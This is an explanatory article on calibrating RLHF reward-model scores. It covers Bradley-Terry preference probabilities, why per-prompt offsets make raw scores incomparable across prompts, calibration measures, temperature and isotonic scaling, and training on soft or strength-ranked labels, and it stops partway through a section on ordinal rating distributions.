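# Calibrating Reward-Model Scores: Comparability Across Prompts and Probabilities of Preference

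## What a reward model is trained to do and what calibration means

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number meant to track human preference. Chatbot developers use it as a stand-in for human judges because a language model in training produces far more text than people could read, and nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer. Developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to score the rest of the text. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model that writes the responses is called the policy.

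Annotators usually choose between responses instead of grading each one, so the meaning of a reward model's score of 2.0 depends on how training turns those choices into numbers. Calibration aims to give those numbers a definite meaning, for instance by ensuring that people prefer a response 80% of the time when the model predicts an 80% chance that they will.

### How developers collect preferences

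*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's early work, in which crowdworkers chatted with a language model and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Both methods produce a list of prompts, each with a preferred response and a rejected one.

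This format discards a good deal of information. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes forms on which annotators mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a five- or eight-point scale, and notes that teams often reduce the marks to a binary label before training. Anthropic's team dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, regardless of how strong the preference was. Lambert also points out that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

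People also disagree about which response is better. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Many pairs have no single right answer, so the quantity to predict is the preference rate, which is the share of human judgements that favour one response over the other. The data seldom show this rate directly because annotators typically compare a given response just once, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.

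### The Bradley-Terry model

OpenAI's team built its reward model from a language model by removing the final layer, which picks the next word, and training the rest to output a single number. To connect such numbers with human choices, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that people prefer A to B is then

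P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A score gap of zero gives 0.5, and large gaps give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

If two responses score 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82% of judgements will favour the first response. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

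Training minimises a loss, averaged over all the pairs in the data:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

In the example, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20, if the annotator chose the first response, and −log 0.18, or 1.70, if the annotator chose the second. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the two scores or reverses their order.

This loss already favours correct probabilities. If 82% of people prefer the first response, the average loss over many judgements is lowest when the gap is 1.5. But each training pair has only one label, so a model that has memorised its training pairs can keep lowering the loss by widening gaps that already agree with the labels. Widening a gap from 1.5 to 3.0 cuts the loss on a correctly ordered pair from 0.20 to 0.05, whether or not 95% of people would agree with the label.

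The formula also rests on an assumption about annotators, which Sun and colleagues make explicit. Suppose every response has a fixed true score, each annotator perceives it with some personal bias, and each picks whichever response looks better. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the differences between those biases have a standard logistic distribution. (A Gaussian distribution gives the closely related Thurstone model.) The spread of the biases must be the same for every prompt, which is a strong requirement. People plausibly differ more over poems than over arithmetic, and if they do, the same true score gap will go with different preference rates on the two kinds of prompt.

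### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Anthropic's team did this while collecting data, most often with n = 16. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores within one prompt. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. There, the size of the score also matters, because a larger reward generally produces a larger change in the policy.

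Other uses compare scores across prompts. The practitioner's tutorial *Reward Modeling* (mrrostam, 2025) includes data filtering, in which a team scores a large dataset and keeps only the best examples for further training. A team might also regenerate any response that scores below a fixed threshold, such as 1.0, which works only if 1.0 means the same thing on every prompt. Routing between models has a similar requirement, because a cheap model answers first and the system passes the prompt to an expensive one if the cheap model's response scores badly.

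How much calibration matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) holds that routing and safety gating need an additional calibration layer, because a single Bradley-Terry score is not the probability that a response is correct. Sun and colleagues, who focus on finding the best response, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly and that developers could do without the Bradley-Terry model altogether. The two positions are compatible because best-of-n selection can still work with badly distorted scores if their order is right, whereas a fixed threshold depends on the values themselves.

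### Calibration and its measures

A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea from single outcomes to rankings, with pairs as a special case. Pair calibration means that people prefer the first response in a fraction p of the pairs where the model gives it probability p of being preferred.

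Pair calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so errors within a group can cancel. Thies and colleagues imagine two kinds of day, both with a 30% forecast of rain. It rains on 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second. If the two kinds are equally common, it rains on 30% of the days overall, and the forecasts count as calibrated. Similarly, a reward model could be overconfident about code and underconfident about poetry and still look calibrated on the two together.

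The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the predictions into bins, take the distance in each bin between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency, and average these distances, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

| Predicted probability | Pairs | First response preferred | Observed frequency | Distance |
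|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.105, so the predicted probabilities are off by about ten percentage points on average.

A reliability diagram plots predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the points at 0.90 and 0.70 fall below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and the point at 0.55 lies slightly above it.

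Many preference datasets always list the preferred response in the same position, so the observed frequency with which the response in that position is preferred is 100%, whatever the model predicts. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this problem by counting every pair twice, once in each order. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) kept a fixed order, so its diagrams cover only half of the probability range.

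A model can also get a perfect ECE without distinguishing better responses from worse ones. If each pair appears in both orders, always predicting 0.5 gives an ECE of zero. The Brier score penalizes such predictions. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if people preferred the first response and 0 if they did not. Lower scores are better. Always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25, while the model in the table scores about 0.232. The table's model would have scored 0.219 if it had predicted the observed frequencies (0.75, 0.60 and 0.60).

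Published calibration results for real reward models are mixed but not alarming. Anthropic plotted how often its models ranked pairs correctly against the score gap and compared the result with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve closely, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. *RewardUQ* found ECEs below 0.1 for reward models built on two small Qwen3 language models, with the smaller ones tending to be overconfident when they clearly favoured one response. An ECE just under 0.1 is still a large error for anyone acting on the probabilities.

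### Right order, wrong probabilities

Within-prompt accuracy, meaning how often a reward model orders two responses to the same prompt as people do, is different from calibration. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 69% prefer A to C. Scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce these rates. Multiplying the scores by five gives 4, 2 and 0, which keeps the order the same but raises the predicted probabilities to 88%, 88% and 98%. Best-of-n would return A under either set of scores, and a benchmark that counts correct orderings would give both sets the same accuracy.

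Thies and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model must pick the best of four responses, and found that well-calibrated models were usually accurate too. The correlation was strong overall, but weakest for mathematics and for prompts with precise, checkable constraints. They suggest that a small mistake on such tasks can ruin the whole answer, so a model's confidence is a less reliable guide to whether it is right.

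### From votes to arena ratings

The Bradley-Terry model also ranks whole language models. On Arena, a public website formerly named Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, users enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site once used Elo, the chess rating system, which has a setting for how far each win or loss moves a rating, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). It now fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

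The result is an arena score, which works like an Elo rating. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chess formula for the chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means a 91% chance. Leads at the top are often much smaller. In a sample leaderboard that accompanied *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, first place led tenth by 63 points, which by this formula gives the leader about a 59% chance of beating tenth place.

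This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. One point of reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points, a conversion that *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* uses. The score gap of 1.5 from the earlier example becomes 261 Elo points, and the Elo formula gives 82% again. Arena multiplies its fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, which it describes as "purely cosmetic". That is true of the ranking, but recovering a probability requires knowing the base of the exponential behind the coefficients. The multiplier that matches the chess formula is 400 if the base is 10 and 174 if the base is e.

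Ranking models in an arena is a much easier statistical problem than scoring responses with a reward model. Sun and colleagues cite a leaderboard of 130 models with more than 1.7 million comparisons, which averages over 26,000 matches per model. A reward model has to score responses that no one has compared, from the text alone.

### Several aims under one name

Researchers may mean different things by "calibrating" a reward model. Some want its predicted probabilities to match observed preference rates, which is pair calibration. Others want a score to show where a response stands among other responses to the same prompt. A third group wants an absolute standard, so that a given score marks a response as acceptable on any prompt. *CHARM* (2025) adjusts scores until the win rates they imply between language models match those from the arena. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) uses the term more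 loosely, to mean adjusting the score gap required between two responses in training according to how much they differ in quality. A separate literature covers whether a chatbot's stated confidence in its answers matches how often it is right.

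## Why raw scores have no common scale across prompts

Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices don't show how an answer to a cooking question compares with an answer to a maths question. A reward model trained on those choices scores both answers, but the scores aren't comparable, because shifting every score for one prompt by the same amount would not change how well the model predicts the annotators' choices.

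### The prompt offset

Take a trained reward model r and build a second one, r′, by adding a constant to the scores for each prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

The constant c(x) is the prompt offset. It can be +6 for one prompt and −40 for another, but every response to the same prompt gets the same amount. For any two responses y₁ and y₂ to prompt x,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

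The score gap stays the same, and so do the Bradley-Terry probability and the training loss, which depend only on the gap. The ranking within each prompt doesn't change either, because one response outscores another exactly when the gap between them is positive. No number of same-prompt comparisons can therefore distinguish r from r′. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats all reward functions that differ only by such an offset as equivalent, and describes the ambiguity as a well-known problem with this family of models.

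The result allows a separate constant for each prompt, and no single threshold can correct for all of them. In its documentation for TRL, a library for training language models, Hugging Face describes only one constant added to all rewards, which is true but understates the problem. A single constant would be harmless because a developer could move any threshold by the same amount.

The proof depends on the kind of judgement people gave. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that if annotators rated single responses and the model learned to reproduce the ratings, adding c(x) would generally move the scores away from the ratings and raise the loss. If annotators compared a response to prompt x₁ with a response to prompt x₂, adding c(x) would change the gap between the two scores by c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the data would show where the two prompts stand relative to each other.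 Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to pick. Most published work compares only responses to the same prompt, and it is not obvious how an annotator should judge whether a poem is better than a mathematical proof.

### Two prompts and a threshold

Suppose prompt A has two responses that score 6 and 5, and prompt B has two that score 1 and −1. The gaps are 1 and 2, so the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time for A and 88% of the time for B. A team that keeps every response scoring above 3 would keep both responses to A and neither to B.

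Adding 6 to B's scores gives 7 and 5, and the team now keeps all four responses. Subtracting 6 from A's scores as well reverses the original result, so that the team keeps both responses to B and neither response to A. If the annotators chose the higher-scoring response each time, the three models have the same loss:

| Model | Scores for A | Scores for B | Average loss | Kept by a threshold of 3 | Top two of the four |
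|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 5 | 1, −1 | 0.22 | Both for A | Both for A |
| B raised by 6 | 6, 5 | 7, 5 | 0.22 | All four | The better one for each prompt |
| B raised by 6, A lowered by 6 | 0, −1 | 7, 5 | 0.22 | Both for B | Both for B |

Because the three models predict identical probabilities, they also have the same within-prompt accuracy and the same expected calibration error. Even if those probabilities were perfectly calibrated, a developer could not tell from them which responses a threshold of 3 would keep.

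### Which uses depend on the offset

Best-of-n sampling does not depend on c(x), because all the candidates answer the same prompt. However, Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that best-of-n can return the least bad of several unacceptable candidates, and a score without a fixed zero cannot be used to detect this.

Comparing two policies by their average scores is also safe if both answer the same prompts. Both averages then include the same average offset, which cancels in their difference. If the policies answer different prompts, the one that gets prompts with higher offsets will look better.

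Pooled selection does depend on the offset, as the last column of the table illustrates, and so do fixed thresholds, including those used for routing. For five of the six reward models Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, a threshold set to keep 30% of the responses in one dataset kept 46% to 60% in another.

Some developers combine several reward models into an ensemble so that one model's mistakes matter less. Averaging the models' scores is safe because it only averages their offsets. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Helping or Herding?* that taking the median or the minimum is not safe. The minimum ranks responses as the model with the lower offset on that prompt does. Suppose one reward model gives two responses 3 and 0, while another gives them 1 and 2. The minimum scores are 1 and 0, so the first response wins. Adding 5 to both of the first model's scores changes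 the minimums to 1 and 2, so the second response wins.

### The offset in reinforcement learning

Developers usually train the policy to earn high scores while staying close to a reference policy, typically a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. They maximise the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that maximises this objective:

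π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference policy writes response y, and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Adding an offset c(x) to r(x, y) multiplies the numerator by exp(c(x)/β). It also multiplies every term in Z(x) by the same factor, and therefore Z(x) itself. The two factors cancel, so the offset doesn't change the optimal policy.

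The size of the score gaps does not cancel. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β).

If the reference policy writes two responses equally often and β is 0.5, a score gap of 1 makes the optimal policy write the higher-scoring response about 7 times as often as the other, and a gap of 2 makes it about 55 times as often. Doubling every gap has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so inflated gaps effectively weaken the penalty for moving away from the reference.

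Real training only approximates this optimum, and the offset can cause problems along the way. The algorithm samples responses and adjusts their probabilities in proportion to the reward, so a large positive offset pushes up the probability of every sampled response, good or bad. These effects cancel over many samples, but with only a few, the policy drifts toward the responses that happened to be sampled. Rafailov and colleagues note that the resulting noise can make training unstable. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as an estimate of the average score for the prompt.

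Another remedy, described in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), is to standardise the scores in each training batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean shifts every score in the batch by the same amount, so the differences between prompts remain. Those differences affect the standard deviation, and therefore the size of the gaps after division. If the four responses in the table formed a batch, their standard deviation would be 3.3 under the original model and 0.96 after raising B's scores by 6. The gap between the two responses to A would shrink to 0.30 in the first case and grow slightly to 1.04 in the second. The two reward models are equally good, but the second would push the policy more than three times as hard on prompt A.

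### How far apart the scores should be

Unlike the offset, the spread of the scores has a correct value in principle. For example, a 70% preference corresponds to a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the two scores.

With only one label per pair, however, a model that memorises its training pairs can lower its training loss by widening the score gaps without limit. If 70% of people agree with the label, a gap of 5 gives an average loss of 1.51 on new judgements, compared with 0.61 for the correct gap and 0.69 for always predicting 50%.

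Training can produce large score gaps. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), reward models that made five passes over their training data reached a loss below 0.04 on general chat and below 0.005 on maths. Losses that low require average gaps of at least 3.2 and 5.3, which correspond to predicted probabilities of about 96% and 99.5%. Such confidence may be justified in maths, where one answer can be right and the other wrong, but it is harder to justify for chat. If every pair were equally contentious, the 73% agreement among OpenAI's labelers would mean that about 84% of labels matched the majority's preference, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.65. The models also ordered more than 99.3% of their training pairs as labelled, so if people disagreed that much over the chat data, the models had learned the minority's labels as well as the majority's.

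Score gaps are limited partly because similar pairs often have conflicting labels. If a model cannot distinguish ten pairs and seven of the labels favour the more concise response, the model fits them best with a gap of 0.85 on all ten. Stopping training early also limits the gaps. When OpenAI's team shuffled all its comparisons into one dataset for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a single pass caused overfitting because each response appeared in several pairs. The team fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

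Large gaps are hard to estimate even without overfitting. Moving from a 50% preference to 51% changes the correct gap by 0.04, but moving from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70. When the preference is strong, small errors in the estimated probability therefore become large errors in the gap, which is why Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses of fairly similar quality.

Annotators' reliability also affects what a score gap means. In one of Sun and colleagues' models, an annotator picks the truly better response with probability σ(k × true gap), where k measures reliability. At k = 0 the annotator is guessing, and at very high k the annotator is almost always right. A reward model trained on these choices learns k times the true gap, because that reproduces the preference rates. Suppose k is 2 for arithmetic and 0.5 for poems. A learned gap of 1 then stands for a true gap of 0.5 between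 two arithmetic answers and a true gap of 2 between two poems. The predicted probabilities are correct in both cases, but treating the two learned gaps as equal differences in quality would be off by a factor of four.

We cannot separate annotators' reliability from the variety of the responses using the labels alone. Sun and colleagues show that if the true scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the share of correct labels depends only on the product of k and s. When that product is 1.41, about 72.5% of labels are correct. Careful annotators choosing between similar responses and careless annotators choosing between very different ones could both produce that figure.

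### Why a network settles on an offset anyway

The loss leaves the offset open, yet a trained network gives every response a definite score, so it must have some offset for every prompt. The reason lies in how it computes the score. In the usual design, which *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out, a language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a final layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers. Split the embedding into a part u(x) that all responses to the prompt share and a part v(x, y) that is specific to the response. With weights w, the score is

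r(x, y) = w · u(x) + w · v(x, y).

The first term is a prompt offset. It is the same for both responses in a training pair, so it cancels out of the score gap, and the pairs give no direct evidence about it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Such a regression cannot estimate a term that cancels from every difference.

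But the same weights multiply both parts. Suppose annotators tend to prefer well-structured answers, so training raises the weights on the features that track structure. A prompt whose responses are almost all well structured will then get a high offset, although no annotator compared it with another prompt.

The offset u(x) also depends partly on chance. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built their reward model by adding a final layer with random weights to a language model. If a feature never differs between the two responses in a pair, the loss doesn't push its weight in any direction, so the weight stays near its random starting value. The same is true of a constant added to the layer's output. Training also changes the rest of the network, which shifts u(x) as a side effect. Two training runs can therefore produce models that agree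 on every pair but have different offsets. These offsets can be large in practice. On one dataset where human ratings hardly varied between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in six models' scores.

### Early repairs

Researchers noticed early on that reward-model scores have no fixed zero. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) rescaled its reward model so that the scores of the original language model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. OpenAI did the same in 2022 with responses written by its labelers, explaining that shifting the rewards does not change the loss.

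Each of these repairs sets one number for the whole dataset, or two if it also fixes the variance, so none of them determines c(x). Suppose the human-written response to prompt A scores 5.5 and the one to prompt B scores 0. Their mean is 2.75, and subtracting it from every score gives 3.25 and 2.25 for A's two other responses and −1.75 and −3.75 for B's. The human-written responses now average zero, but both of A's other responses still outscore both of B's. This was enough for these teams, who wanted a convenient starting point for reinforcement learning and didn't need to compare scores across prompts.

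Eisenstein and colleagues went further because they needed to take medians and minimums across an ensemble. They added a penalty for each training pair:

penalty = η · (r(x, preferred) + r(x, rejected))²,

where η is a small positive number. (The paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, but the stated aim is to pull the sum toward zero.) The original loss depends only on the difference between the two scores and the penalty only on their sum, so in principle a model can satisfy both. The scores of 6 and 5 for prompt A would become 0.5 and −0.5, while B's scores of 1 and −1 already add up to zero.

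This penalty fixes an offset for each prompt in the training data, and the model has to generalise from those to new prompts. Zero now means roughly "as good as the typical training response to this prompt". If both responses to A were excellent and both to B were terrible, the penalty would still centre both pairs on zero, so a positive score would not mean that a response is good. The penalty also doesn't stop the gap between paired scores from growing, since 50 and −50 still add up to zero.

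Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, sets each prompt's offset as a by-product. DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and the policy implies a reward of β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). That reward is zero when the trained policy and the reference policy are equally likely to write the response. Zero is therefore well defined for every prompt, but the reward measures a change in probability, so a bad response can still have a positive reward.

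Centring remains optional in current training code. TRL includes Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty, with a recommended weight of 0.01, but it was off by default as of August 2026, as in the April 2025 documentation. EasyDeL, another training library, applies the penalty by default, with a weight of 0.1. With default settings, the same preference data can therefore produce centred scores in EasyDeL and scores with arbitrary offsets in TRL.

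## Fitting score gaps to observed preference rates

Any offset that a training library leaves in the scores doesn't change the gap between two responses to the same prompt. The first view of calibration concerns only that gap, which should predict how often people prefer one response to the other. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as the true share of annotators who prefer the first response. Thies and colleagues want the probabilities to distinguish consensus from controversy. A response can win with 55% of the votes or with 95%, but at 55% almost half of the annotators disagree.

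*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives another reason to care about the size of a preference. Suppose an AI system must choose between a risky action, which usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe, and a safe one with mediocre results. The choice depends on how much better or worse each of the three outcomes is, not just on their order.

Developers can correct the probabilities after training, or they can change the training so that the gaps come out right.

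### Correcting probabilities after training

Temperature scaling divides every score gap by one positive number T, the temperature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / T).

To find T, a developer takes comparisons that the reward model was not trained on, computes the score gap for each, and picks the T that gives the lowest average loss on the annotators' choices. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities toward 50%, and one below 1 moves them toward 0% or 100%.

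Suppose the reward model predicts 95% for pairs with a gap of 3, but people agree with it only 80% of the time. An 80% preference corresponds to a gap of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so the temperature T should be 3/1.39, or about 2.2. Dividing by the same T lowers the prediction for a gap of 1 from 73% to 61%, and for a gap of 6 from 99.8% to 94%. This doesn't change which response has the higher score, so within-prompt accuracy stays the same.

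Platt scaling fits a slope a and a shift b, and predicts σ(a × gap + b). For comparisons, b should be zero, because swapping the two responses negates the gap, and the two predictions add up to 100% only if b = 0. Platt scaling then becomes temperature scaling with T = 1/a. A nonzero shift would mean that annotators favour whichever response comes first, which is worth measuring but is unrelated to quality.

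Isotonic regression drops the logistic curve and assumes only that a larger gap never means a lower preference rate. The usual algorithm sorts the comparisons by gap and looks for neighbouring groups in which the rate falls as the gap grows. It merges such neighbours, gives them their average rate, and repeats until no falls remain. Here is an invented example with 200 judgements at each gap:

| Score gap | Observed preference rate | No correction | Temperature of 2.2 | Isotonic regression |
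|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 73% | 61% | 67% |
| 2 | 66% | 88% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 80% | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 98% | 86% | 87.5% |

The rate falls from 68% to 66% between the first two rows, so isotonic regression merges them. This method fits the data more closely than the temperature does, but it also fits some of the noise. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes it as the more powerful method and the more prone to overfitting.

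*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* suggests refitting the temperature on 50 to 200 labelled examples when a model moves to a new domain. That is enough for a rough correction. If all the pairs had a gap of 3 and people agreed with the model on 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval for T would run from about 1.7 to 2.8 with 200 judgements, and from 1.3 to 3.8 with 50.

The kind of label matters as much as the number of labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that reward-model developers commonly reduce several annotators' choices to a majority vote. If each annotator has an 80% chance of preferring response A, a majority of five independent annotators will prefer A 94% of the time. A model that predicts 95% then looks almost perfectly calibrated against majority votes, and the fitted temperature is 1.08 instead of the 2.2 that single votes would give. Single votes avoid this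 problem because they favour A 80% of the time across many such pairs.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) raises the same concern about classifiers, whose calibration is usually fitted as if each example had one correct label. Its test data include labels from about 51 people per image and 100 judgements per ambiguous sentence pair. When annotators split almost evenly, a classifier confident in one answer is miscalibrated even if that answer matches the majority.

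### Why the fit says nothing about a single score

Dividing scores of 6 and 3 by a temperature T of 2.2 gives about 2.7 and 1.4, and the gap between them corresponds to the intended 80% preference rate. The fit uses only score differences, so the prompt offset remains in the scaled scores, divided by T.

Applying the logistic function to a single rescaled score gives the probability that people would prefer that response to one that scores zero. For a score of 2.8, σ(2.8) is about 94%, but the comparisons don't fix what zero means, so this probability is hard to interpret on its own.

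*The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a version of Platt scaling for single scores, which estimates the probability that a response is good as σ(a × score + b). Fitting it requires labels marking individual responses as good or bad, which are more expensive and more subjective than comparisons. This probability also differs from the probability of preference, because a good response can still lose to a better one.

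### Training on several votes per pair

If several people judge each pair, the share q who prefer response A can replace the single label in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) calls this share a soft preference label. Writing g for the score gap between A and B, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

loss = −q · log σ(g) − (1 − q) · log σ(−g).

The slope of this loss is σ(g) − q, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of votes. If four of five annotators prefer A, the best gap is 1.39, and widening it to 5 raises the loss from 0.50 to 1.01. A model that memorises the pair therefore stops at 1.39, whereas with one label it could keep widening the gap forever. Listing the five votes as five separate training pairs works equally well, because their average loss has the same formula.

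A few votes still give only a coarse estimate of the preference rate. If the true rate for A is 80%, four annotators will all choose A 41% of the time, and on those pairs the loss again keeps falling as the score gap widens.

On a fixed budget, collecting more votes per pair also means labelling fewer pairs. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) examines this trade-off for autoraters, which are language models prompted to compare two responses. It compares 5,000 prompts with ten labels each to 50,000 prompts with one label each, at the same budget. The autorater learns to match the distribution of the ten labels, while the single labels are used for reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score or the logarithm of the predicted probability. The labels came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, because most preference datasets have too few human judgements per pair. An autorater calibrated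 to these labels therefore predicts how often Gemini would choose a response, which may differ from how often people would.

Training on more votes per pair doesn't guarantee better predictions on new pairs. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models gave similar score gaps to pairs whether annotators agreed or disagreed about them, even after training on every annotator's labels. To do better, a model has to predict from the text alone which comparisons will divide people.

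Halpern and colleagues use the vote shares to train a small set of reward models. Each model votes for the response it scores higher, and the weighted share of votes for A is the predicted preference rate. They add one model at a time, fitting each to the remaining error. These sets had a lower squared error than the best possible single reward function. The comparison favors the sets because the single function casts only one all-or-nothing vote. On a pair with an 80% preference, such a vote has a squared error of at least 0.04, while a Bradley-Terry model that predicted 80% would have none.

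A set of reward models can represent preferences that no single score can. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No three scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A, so neither soft labels nor a temperature could make one reward model fit these rates. Three reward models, one for each ranking, fit them exactly.

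### Learning the strength of a preference

Kaufmann and colleagues look for other evidence of how strong a preference is, such as how quickly an annotator chose, whether the annotator called the preference clear or slight, or how many annotators agreed. These signals are hard to compare across people because some annotators are faster than others. Their method, ResponseRank, therefore compares signals only within groups where they should mean the same thing, such as all the choices by one annotator.

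Within each group, ResponseRank sorts the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and adds a dummy comparison with a gap of zero at the end. It then trains the reward model to reproduce that order. If g₁, …, g_k are the score gaps between preferred and rejected responses, starting with the strongest preference, the loss is

loss = −Σⱼ log [exp(gⱼ) / (exp(gⱼ) + exp(gⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(g_k) + 1)].

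The 1 in the denominator comes from the dummy comparison, since exp(0) = 1. This term penalizes negative gaps, so the model still learns which response people preferred. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

If a reward model gives a gap of 2 to a strong preference and 1 to a weak one, the loss that accounts for preference strength is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, that loss rises to 1.53. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases, because both gaps have the right sign and its formula ignores preference strength.

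The team tested ResponseRank on MultiPref, a dataset with 5,323 prompts and four annotations per comparison, and averaged the results over 30 training runs. Ranking comparisons by agreement between annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over a Bradley-Terry model, and matched that model's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the preference strength that annotators stated added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response time did poorly. The team suspects that MultiPref's annotators took longer because they also had to fill in categories and justifications, which would obscure the link between response time and preference strength.

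The signal that worked best requires several annotators per comparison, so it costs as much as soft labels. These results also measure accuracy rather than calibration. ResponseRank learns which gaps should be larger than others, but multiplying all the gaps by five would keep their order and lower the loss further on correctly ranked comparisons. Pearson distance correlation, the measure that Kaufmann and colleagues propose for learned preference strength, is designed to be unaffected by such rescaling. A developer who wanted probabilities would still need to fit a temperature afterwards.

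### Predicting a distribution of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The model reads a prompt and a response, and its probabilities for the nine digits as the next word, rescaled to add up to 1, become the distribution. The chance that people prefer A to B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's:

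P(A preferred to B) = Σₛ P(A is rated s) · P(B is rated below s).

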